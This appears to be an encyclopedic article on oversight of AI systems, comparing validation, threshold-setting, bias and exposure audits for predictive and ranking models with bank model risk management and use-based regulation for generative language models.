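# Incident reporting and oversight for generative language models

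## Predictive, ranking and generative systems, and the tools built for the first two

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means testing AI systems, limiting what they may do and finding out what happened when they cause harm. Incident reporting is part of finding out what happened. A company tells a regulator or the public that one of its systems caused or contributed to harm, or broke a set limit. Most of the methods now in use were developed for software with one narrow job, such as estimating the chance that a borrower defaults or ranking search results. Products built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, do many jobs, including writing letters, answering questions and operating other software. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that policymakers spent a decade building tools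 for narrow systems, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for general ones. There is dispute over which tools still work and what must supplement them.

### Three systems in one personnel office

Take an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year and uses software at three points.

A predictive system is a model trained for one task, such as scoring job applicants. It takes fixed facts about each person, such as years of experience and test results, and estimates the chance that the person would be doing the job well after a year. Developers gather past cases, pair each with its recorded outcome, and train the model to reproduce the outcomes from the facts. The correct answer for a new applicant does not exist yet, but everyone can agree on what it will look like.

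It then puts the applicants in order for a recruiter, using a ranking system. Search engines and social media feeds do the same with web pages and posts. A ranking system takes a set of items and a purpose, here filling a vacancy, and produces an ordered list. The order can't be checked against a fact in the way a predicted loan default can. The recruiter can say afterwards which candidates deserved the time, but that judgement depends partly on the list, since people seldom read to the bottom.

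Finally, the employer uses a generative language system to draft letters to applicants. The system takes an instruction, the application and perhaps the firm's pay policy, and produces text. It may also call tools, for instance to enter an interview in a calendar. Thousands of different letters would be acceptable, and nobody has written a correct one in advance. A letter can also contain errors that nobody has listed, such as promising a salary the firm never approved or giving a rejected applicant a false reason. The underlying model was not trained specifically to write personnel letters. Wang and colleagues explain that developers train such a model by hiding words in running text and having it fill them in, and that its ability to do other tasks comes from this training. The employer is the system's deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The developer, which trained the model,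 may not know that the employer exists.

### Choosing a threshold

The standard check on a predictive system is the held-out test set. The developer keeps some past cases out of training, runs the model on them and compares its scores with the known outcomes. Wang and colleagues identify three advantages that this kind of test gains from having a single task: the target is obvious, the range of inputs is bounded, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test. In hiring, however, the employer knows only how the people it hired performed, so its test set leaves out most of the people the model will score.

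A score changes nothing until somebody picks a threshold, the value above which the employer acts. Say that acting means offering an interview. A false alarm is an interview with an unsuitable applicant and costs *F*. A miss is a suitable applicant turned away and costs *M*. If *p* is the chance that an applicant is suitable, interviewing costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the money is wasted only when the person is unsuitable. Rejecting costs *pM*. Interviewing is cheaper when

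(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*,

which rearranges to *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and so to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wasted interview costs €100 and a lost good hire costs €400, the threshold is 100/500, or 0.2. The table below shows invented outcomes for all 10,000 applicants, as if the firm had hired everyone and observed the results.

| Score | Applicants | Suitable | Unsuitable | Cost of interviewing them all | Cost of rejecting them all |
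|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 250 | 4,750 | €475,000 | €100,000 |
| 0.15 | 2,500 | 375 | 2,125 | €212,500 | €150,000 |
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 | €105,000 | €180,000 |
| 0.50 | 700 | 350 | 350 | €35,000 | €140,000 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 60 | €6,000 | €96,000 |

Rejection is cheaper in the top two rows and interviewing is cheaper in the other three, which matches the rule. With a threshold of 0.2, the firm interviews 2,500 people, finds 1,040 of the 1,665 suitable candidates (a sensitivity of 62%) and incurs costs of €396,000. Costs would rise to €458,500 with a threshold of 0.1 and to €471,000 with a threshold of 0.4.

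The rule holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people who score 0.30 turn out to be suitable. If only 15% did, interviewing the applicants in that row would cost €127,500 and rejecting them would cost €90,000, so the firm would waste money by following the rule. The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. A suitable applicant who gets no interview loses something too, but *M* includes that loss only if the employer adds it.

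Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody has worked it out. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its designers wanted to catch 80% of cases without wearing out the staff with false alarms. They settled on a threshold of 0.05 and caught 76%. They worked from performance targets and did not weigh the two errors against each other, but if the scores are calibrated, 0.05 is the right threshold for someone who thinks a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless check.

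### A threshold that failed in use

Hospitals also provide a well-documented example of a predictive model failing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of health software, released a model that gave each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. With the alert threshold at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts on 18% of all patients, and choosing that many patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases.

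Only 12% of the alerts were right. By the cost rule, such an alert still deserves a response if a missed case does more than about seven times as much harm as a wasted check. The missed cases were the bigger problem, and moving the threshold could not have fixed it. The area under the curve, the usual measure of how well a model separates cases across all thresholds, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The Epic model's was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

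Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined a correct answer. Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to find sepsis that doctors had already found. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the two sides defined onset and timing differently, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Even for a predictive system, someone has to decide what the correct answer is, and that decision limits how good the test can be.

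Epic's revised model does better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the alarm could perform very differently at a hospital that used another's threshold. At those local thresholds, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still running the original version in August 2025.

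### Drift, back-tests and comparisons between groups

A model that passes its test can still become less accurate over time. To back-test a model trained on applications up to 2023, the employer runs it on applications from 2024 and compares its scores with the applicants' actual outcomes. US guidance to banks on model risk treats such comparisons as routine. If the results worsen from year to year, the likely cause is drift, meaning that the applicants, or the link between their qualifications and their success, no longer match the training data. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, call this decline inevitable for single-task medical models because populations always change.

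Covid-19 brought such a change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker on average. A monitor that tracked only the alert rate would still have detected the change, and it would not have needed any diagnoses to do so.

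Bias audits also use these numbers. Suppose that 6,000 of the employer's applicants are men and 4,000 are women, and that a threshold of 0.2 lets through 1,700 men and 800 women. The selection rates are 28% and 20%, and the ratio between them is 0.71. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign. An auditor cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the model is unfair, and would also compare the shares of suitable women and suitable men that the firm missed. The auditor can calculate selection rates from a list of decisions, but needs known outcomes to make this second comparison. In the 2026 sepsis study, the fairness audit compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the model's performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group.

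### Ranking and exposure

In a ranking, small differences in score can turn into large differences in attention. If a recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the 51st applicant gets no attention, however close the scores. Auditors use the term "exposure" for the attention that a position brings. A common measure gives place *k* a weight of 1/log₂(*k* + 1), so the first place counts 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. If three men take the first three places and three women the next three, the men's weights add up to 2.13 and the women's to 1.17. The women get 55% of the men's exposure, even if all six scores are nearly equal.

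An auditor can test a ranking system from outside the company by submitting applications that differ in one respect, or by opening test accounts on a social network, and recording what appears where. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) cites a study of this general kind, which looked for political bias in the feed of the social network X before a German federal election. Auditors who work with the company get a closer view, but the company may withhold information that affects the results. The same paper describes a collaboration in which the platform did not disclose temporary changes it had made to its algorithms for the 2020 US presidential election, so the results could have made its normal performance look better than it was.

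The European Union's Digital Services Act turns parts of this practice into law. In the Council of the EU's 2022 text, Article 27 requires online platforms to publish, in plain language, the main criteria that determine what their systems recommend and the reasons for the weight of each. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties once the European Commission designates them. Every year, they must assess the systemic risks from their design and algorithms, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or minors. They must also act to reduce those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 38, as reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires them to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. None of this applies to the employer's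 internal shortlist, which is neither a platform nor a search engine.

Researchers can ask the company for data that is already public, or apply to a regulator for vetted status to get more, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set the procedure for vetted access, which opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Vetted researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them.

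### A chatbot under the rules for search engines

On 31 August 2026 the Commission applied this regime to a chatbot for the first time, designating OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that the search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, and that the compliance deadline is the end of November. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 instead, which fits the four months that the act allows, so the heavier duties have not yet taken effect as of early December 2026.

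It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the DSA's requirements will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use it to chat and that a chat need not involve a search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. They expect more confidently that the risk assessment will cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, since that affects which publishers people see. The tools built for ranking systems fit this part of ChatGPT because it also concerns exposure.

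These tools fit the answer itself less well. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, notes that a chatbot usually gives one output while a feed gives many, and that a chatbot's developer filters content before the user sees it, while a social network mostly removes posts afterwards. Appel regards most such differences as matters of degree, which seems right for researcher access and audits but is harder to accept for exposure. An auditor can compare the first item in a list with the tenth, but a single answer doesn't allow that comparison, and nothing on the screen shows that the filter held something back.

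### Language models that score and rank

The terms "predictive", "ranking" and "generative" describe a system's use better than its technology. Suppose the employer replaces its old scoring model with a language model that reads each application and returns a score from 0 to 100. All the tools for predictive systems still apply. The employer can run the model on past applicants, check whether people who score 80 succeed more often than people who score 60, set a threshold by the cost rule and compare selection rates between men and women. If the model ranks the applicants, exposure audits apply as well. This overlap already exists in hospitals. Kellogg and colleagues list classification, including the prediction of outcomes, among the uses of language models in medicine.

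Wang and colleagues caution that a general-purpose model adapted to a prediction task remains general-purpose for regulatory purposes. The two views are compatible. The tests work on any number that can be checked against an outcome, whatever produced it, but the reason for repeating them is different with a language model. A conventional model learns from one population and performs worse as that population changes. Kellogg and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this of a language model, because it did not learn from a particular population; its performance varies instead with the wording of the prompt, the setting and the age of its knowledge, and its vendor may update it without the deployer's knowledge. A yearly back-test timed to catch changes in the applicants could miss a change in the model between tests. If the model also writes a short explanation of each score, the held-out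 test checks the score but not the explanation.

There are three main positions on how to oversee those sentences and the letters. The first would extend model risk management, in which banks inventory, validate, monitor and independently challenge their quantitative models. The second would govern each use, and draws on four differences that Wang and colleagues find between general-purpose and task-specific AI. The third would oversee the developer. The disagreement is over five practical questions: whether thresholds can govern generated text, for instance by making a system abstain when its confidence is low; whether people catch errors by checking outside the chat; whether limits on prompts and data work; whether disclosure informs the people it is meant for; and which incidents a company must report, to whom and how fast.

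## The case for extending model risk management to language models

Banks already employ people to look for faults in the banks' own models. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this practice, model risk management, in guidance known as SR 11-7. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA, describes SR 11-7 as the template that supervisors in other countries then followed.

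Some specialists would apply existing model risk management to language models. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), thinks banks are wrong to treat AI as a new category with its own committee, policy and consultants. He would put the most consequential uses through the existing programme and have the bank record each gap and the control that compensates for it. He expects gaps where outputs vary from run to run, where the bank did not train the model and where vendors update it continuously. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now.

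Extending model risk management to language models saves money, but the better argument is that it prevents gaps in oversight. Suppose a bank uses a conventional credit model to decide loan applications and a language model to draft letters to the people it turns down. Each letter must give the reasons for the decision, which come from the credit model. If one department validates the score and another reviews the letters under separate AI rules, both can do their work properly without anyone checking that the reasons in the letter match those behind the score. With both models in a single inventory, one validator can test the whole process. CRA notes that agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, frequently contain traditional models. Separate systems of control would therefore divide the oversight of a single product.

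A bank's validators also have the authority already to delay a model that a profitable department wants to launch, whereas a new AI committee would have to earn that authority first.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method or system that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, notes that the complexity requirement is new and that methods based only on "mathematical" theories no longer count. Both changes shrink banks' model inventories. A drafting assistant would fit this definition poorly even if the agencies had never mentioned generative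 AI. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word, but a bank that drafts a letter with one uses the text without looking at those probabilities.

The scrutiny a model gets depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on it. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in its use. A material model warrants full validation, which has three components. An assessment of conceptual soundness checks whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what then happened, and ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as conditions change. Throughout, the agencies want "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the influence to get a model changed.

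SR 26-2 is not binding. Banks will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, though the agencies can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they rely on many or complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. Smaller banks may get more guidance from state agencies. These agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and in September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI.

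The guidance's third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving." But the agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. A bank with a drafting assistant therefore has to work out for itself which controls are suitable, and it may have to explain its choice. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

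The footnote sorts systems by technology, and supporters of extension can fairly object to the result. A language model that reads a loan application and returns a probability of default produces a quantitative estimate, and all three components of validation can be applied to it. Read literally, the footnote still puts that model out of scope, while an ordinary statistical model that produces the same number is in scope.

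### Applying the components to a drafting assistant

Suppose the bank sends 20,000 letters a month to applicants it has declined. The assistant, which runs on a vendor's language model, drafts each letter from the case file and a system prompt (the standing instructions that the bank places before every request). An employee reads each draft before it goes out.

Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data or methods. The assistant's inventory entry should therefore record the underlying model and its version, because if the complaints department's assistant runs on the same model, one vendor update changes both assistants. CRA would also have banks list each use separately, with its purpose and the people it affects.

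Banks would have to adapt tiering for letters. The agencies suggest measuring exposure by portfolio size, but letters have no portfolio, so a bank can instead count them and estimate what a bad one would cost. The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, but a letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal hurts the applicant first. She may spend a year paying down a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal. The bank loses money only if she complains or sues, or a regulator notices. CRA advises banks to weigh non-financial consequences as well, since fair lending failures often begin as legal problems.

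In a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying uses by their potential consequences, the agency given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. By that logic, most drafting assistants belong in a low tier, but the assistant discussed here should be in a higher one because it drafts messages to customers about decisions that affect them, even though an employee reads every draft.

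Conceptual soundness seems the hardest component to carry over, because nobody at the bank can review the reasoning behind billions of learned parameters. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the agencies accept interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models. For example, a validator could give the same case files to another model and study the letters that disagree. The validator can also review whatever the bank designed itself in the ordinary way, checking whether the system prompt restricts the assistant to reasons recorded in the credit file and what the assistant writes when the file contains none.

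Outcomes analysis requires a clear outcome to measure. A loan either defaults or it doesn't, but a letter written by a language model can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so the bank has to divide the letter into parts and find a standard for each.

| Part of the letter | Standard for comparison | Can the bank back-test it on old cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and amounts | Account record | Yes, by software |
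| Reasons for the refusal | Reasons stored with the credit decision | Yes, though someone must judge paraphrases |
| Promises and deadlines | Bank policy on the date of the letter | Yes, if the bank kept the old policy |
| Required content | Checklist from the legal department | Yes |
| Clarity and tone | Ratings by trained reviewers | Only with new ratings |
| The customer's response | Complaints, calls and appeals | No |

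The last row can't be back-tested because the customers in the old cases received different letters. The evidence has to come from live use, and it is patchy because an applicant who gets a plausible but false reason has no apparent cause to complain. Employees' corrections to drafts are another possible measure and are easy to collect, but a fall in corrections may mean either that the drafts have improved or that employees have stopped reading them closely.

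For the parts with a clear standard, a bank can work out how many letters to check. If a share *p* of letters gives a wrong reason, the chance that a random sample of *n* letters contains no such error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, which at this bank could still mean almost 200 wrong letters a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or about 20 letters a month, reviewers would need a clean sample of about 3,000. Materiality gives the bank a reason to check 3,000 refusal letters but only 300 internal memos, or none.

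The same formula applies to variation between runs. If a case file produces a wrong reason in 2% of runs, a single run has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and 50 runs still have a 36% chance of missing it. Running thousands of old files once each gives a good estimate of the average error rate but a poor idea of which files are prone to errors.

Ongoing monitoring, as the agencies describe it, responds to changes in products, clients, data and markets. These are changes in the bank's own business and circumstances, so a bank that watches only for them will miss unannounced vendor updates. Kellogg and colleagues worry about such updates and propose monitoring capabilities that many tasks share. Within model risk management, the bank can keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun it whenever the version changes, and also on a schedule in case the vendor gives no notice. The set must be large.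 If an update doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, a set of 300 cases will show about 3 errors before and 6 after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 3,000 cases, the figures would be about 30 and 60, and that difference is unlikely to be chance.

### What a vendor will reveal

Under SR 26-2, a bank that buys a model should understand its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology, but say the principles still apply. CRA considers this a demanding standard for community banks, which have little leverage over a major provider, and sees a case for pooling validation across the industry.

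Disclosing training data would also be less useful for a language model than for a credit score. The vendor of a credit score can say which loans it used, from which years, and a bank can judge whether those borrowers resemble its own. Even if the developer of a language model listed every text in its training data, the bank could not tell from the list whether the assistant would correctly state why credit was refused. Google, which sells AI models to banks, argued in a white paper on machine learning in risk models that extensive testing of outcomes should be the primary evidence that such a model is sound. It considers documentation sufficient if the bank can use it to run and validate the model and to understand its design, theory and logic. Google has an interest in a standard that lets developers withhold proprietary details, but it is probably right about testing in the case of a drafting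 assistant, because the bank can run those tests itself.

A contract can cover things that only the vendor can supply: a version number, notice before an update, the right to stay on an old version while the bank retests, and prompt reports of failures that other customers have found. The agencies have not yet settled what they expect of such contracts. They proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September and later gave the public more time to respond (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

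Effective challenge is easier to transfer, since it depends on people. A validator can write case files with contradictory facts or missing documents, see how the assistant handles them, and block its release. But few banks will pay people to read 3,000 letters after every update, so many will be tempted to have a second language model check them. In response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, the small vendor Certavixx Technologies warned that effective challenge is lost if the checking system shares models, data or dependencies with the system under review. A checker built on the same underlying model may accept errors it would have made itself. The bank can choose a checker from a different developer and have people recheck a random sample of its results, including letters it passed.

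### Supervisors who kept AI inside

Canada and the United Kingdom, by contrast, are explicitly including AI in their guidance on model risk, according to CRA. Canada's banking supervisor treats essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model, so the drafting assistant would count even if its letters are not quantitative estimates. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority restated the ideas of SR 11-7 as five principles, which took effect in May 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has issued guidance specific to AI, but based it on inventories and materiality assessments, along with fairness and explainability.

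A bank that operates in Toronto and New York will therefore need an inventory that covers its language models, whatever the US agencies decide. CRA recommends a single framework, tiered by materiality, that follows the most demanding rule wherever rules overlap. These regimes show that other supervisors think model risk management can be extended to language models, but CRA gives no data on whether banks subject to them catch more bad letters.

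### Whether the exclusion counts against the tools

A sceptic can answer that the US agencies knew model risk management better than anyone and still left generative AI out, which suggests that the tools don't fit. The usual reply is that the agencies cited novelty and rapid change, not unsuitability. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes this reply and argues that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework.

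The reply is right about the footnote but leaves out what the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said two weeks later. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) explained that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose and "in unintended ways", and that technologies like AI "may require a different approach". Her doubt was about whether the approach suits AI, as well as about timing. But she also asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, which suggests she had not ruled them all out.

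In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they planned to put that question to the public by issuing a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association welcomed the plan. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by early December, so there are no responses to consider.

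The nearest substitute is what banking groups told the White House science office when it asked about AI regulation more broadly. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government to clarify how existing guidance on model risk and third-party risk applied to AI. The Bank Policy Institute, quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, called for modernising "legacy model risk frameworks". Both groups represent banks and wanted lighter or clearer rules, but they asked for the framework to be revised, whereas the agencies withdrew it for generative AI.

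The OCC has since restored part of it. Its November framework, which calls AI "super intelligence" following a recent executive order, is meant to supplement existing model risk management, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Like SR 26-2, it sets no requirements for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers certain principles of model risk management instructive for these systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to varying outputs and continuously updated models. Meghji listed much the same difficulties. The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

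The Global Association of Risk Professionals raises a more serious objection than the footnote. GARP (2026) argues that SR 11-7 assumed that a model has a bounded scope, that its parameters are stable, and that someone can reconstruct afterwards how it reached a decision. A bank can come close to meeting these conditions for the refusal letters. It can restrict the assistant to one kind of letter, hold the vendor to a fixed version, and store every case file, prompt and draft, although these records will not show why the assistant produced a given draft. A general chat assistant that employees use for whatever comes up does not meet the condition of bounded scope, and no validator can list in advance the outcomes to test.

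## The case for governing each use rather than the model

Nobody can fully validate a general chat assistant, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. For this reason, Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should usually govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself. A bank that gives a false reason for refusing a loan would be liable under lending law whether a clerk or a language model wrote the letter. They call such rules "tech-neutral" because the rules govern an activity and its consequences, regardless of the technology used.

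### Four differences from task-specific AI

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, the first version of the paper by Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), contrasted "predictive" with "generative" AI. The current version keeps the four differences and three recommendations but uses the terms "task-specific" and "general-purpose" AI. These terms suit the argument better because a general-purpose model can also make predictions.

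The first difference is that general-purpose models have a wider range of uses. Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants helps someone make a decision about a person, so the risks are alike and one set of rules on notice, explanation and discrimination can cover all three. A general-purpose model can also write a children's story, draft a legal document or produce computer code. The story may be unsuitable for children, the legal document may cite cases that don't exist, and the code may have security holes. Wang and colleagues find no regulatory aim that connects these uses. A rule that covered them all would have to ignore what makes each one risky and could address only technical properties such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

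A language model is also harder to evaluate than a single-task model, because its tests lack a clear target, bounded inputs and repeatable results. Evaluators measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may be a poor guide to performance on real tasks. Results may also change with a different prompt or after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose.

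Testing a model on its own also leaves out its users and the checks around it. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047 for this reason. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Their objection is stronger for errors than for dangerous abilities. If a model invents a court case, the law firm using it may or may not catch the error, but the model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen depends much less on who is asking.

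Third, general-purpose models raise legal problems that scoring models rarely did. They can reproduce protected works, defame people, clone voices for fraud and perhaps help someone build a weapon. Each problem belongs to a body of law with its own specialists. Copyright lawyers argue about originality and fair use, while weapons control relies on precaution, restrictions on materials and international oversight. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI framework would leave out these specialists.

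Finally, more firms share responsibility for a language model. An employer and the developer of its hiring model often work together, and both know what the model is for. A language model may pass from its developer to a firm that fine-tunes it, then to another that builds it into an application, and then to a law office. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. US product law also limits the liability of a component's maker, but that limit depends on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the court may have to reconstruct who altered what. The revised paper expands on the cost of such litigation and adds a warning that companies may exploit the geographical limits of the EU's AI Act to serve European customers while avoiding its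 duties.

### A children's story and a legal brief

The first recommendation is to choose regulatory targets by function and consequences. If a publisher uses a model to write a children's story and a law firm uses the same model to draft a court brief, regulators would consider each use separately.

| | Children's story | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Unsuitable content, copying of a protected work | Invented cases, leaks of client information |
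| Who answers for the text | The publisher | The lawyer who files it |
| Main existing duties | Copyright and consumer law | Duties to the court and the client |
| Who can act on a failure | Rights holders, consumer authorities | The judge, the client, the professional regulator |
| High-risk under the EU's AI Act? | No | Not when a party's lawyer uses the tool |

When a publisher uses a language model to write printed children's stories, an editor can read each story before any child does. If the publisher instead offers an app in which children talk to the model, nobody reads the text first, and data protection law applies to what the children type. The publisher's duties change with the use, even though the model is the same.

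The AI Act makes similarly fine distinctions for court-related uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) excludes tools that lawyers use to prepare their filings from the high-risk class, since a lawyer does not act on behalf of a judicial authority. It includes tools that draft a judge's reasoning but exempts those that only polish the style of a judgment the judge has already written. These distinctions depend on the text's influence on a decision, as Wang and colleagues want, but the high-risk duties for such uses will not apply until 2 December 2027.

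Rules aimed at one technology give people a reason to switch to another. The revised paper's example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained similar commercial traits outside the rules. The 2025 version had used Aereo, which gave each customer a tiny antenna to retransmit television without the obligations of a cable service. The crops are the better example because Aereo's workaround failed. The US Supreme Court looked at what the service did and held that it infringed copyright.

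### Why compute and model size are weak proxies for harm

Legislators who want to regulate models directly need a way to decide which ones to cover. The most common criterion is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, and some US state laws now rely on it. Regulators can also use the amount of training data or scores on capability and safety tests. All these criteria describe the model, so they are the same whether it is used to write a children's story or a legal brief.

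Wang and colleagues argue that compute thresholds miss dangerous systems and catch harmless ones. A bot that spreads false news may need little compute, while a climate model may need a great deal. Thresholds become outdated as developers achieve the same capability with less compute, and changes made after training can improve a model considerably. *Lineage Entries*, from the US technology policy programme Aspen Digital, adds that bias, misinformation and privacy violations occur in general-purpose models of any size, and that developers may work to stay under the threshold without making their models safer.

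In a footnote to the revised paper, Wang and colleagues concede that catching too much or too little is strictly a fault of fixed rules, not of technology-specific law. A speed limit has the same fault. A technology-specific law could instead require "adequate safeguards" on a model and let a regulator judge what is adequate. They think technology-specific laws tend to become fixed rules because legislators choose them for ease of administration. A rule based on compute is indeed easy to administer, because a regulator can verify the compute and apply the rule before anyone is harmed.

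They would therefore use technical criteria as a last resort, when three conditions hold: tech-neutral rules are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. They suggest that a requirement for image generators to block sexual images of real people might qualify, since the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. Catastrophic risks might qualify too, because compensation would come too late.

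Their third recommendation is to look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs an idea, the genetic data, a living pathogen, and then the means to grow, test and release it. Regulators should list the obstacles at each stage, work out which ones existing law depends on, and ask whether AI weakens them. When a model supplies biological knowledge, controls on laboratories and hazardous materials probably keep much of their effect, while a policy of removing sensitive methods from published papers would lose more. But controls on materials could also fail if a model found a route that used uncontrolled materials.

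The same method works for the legal brief. Inventing a convincing precedent used to take effort and dishonesty, and judges could rely on those obstacles. A language model removes both, so someone has to check the citations, and the courts have decided that whoever files the document should do it.

### Placing the duty on the professional

In England and Wales, judicial guidance already makes lawyers responsible for everything they put before a court. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice, notes in its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) that the conduct rules for solicitors and barristers forbid misleading the court or advancing points that are not properly arguable. A lawyer who relies on an invented case breaks those rules no matter what produced it, and the court can refer the lawyer to a regulator.

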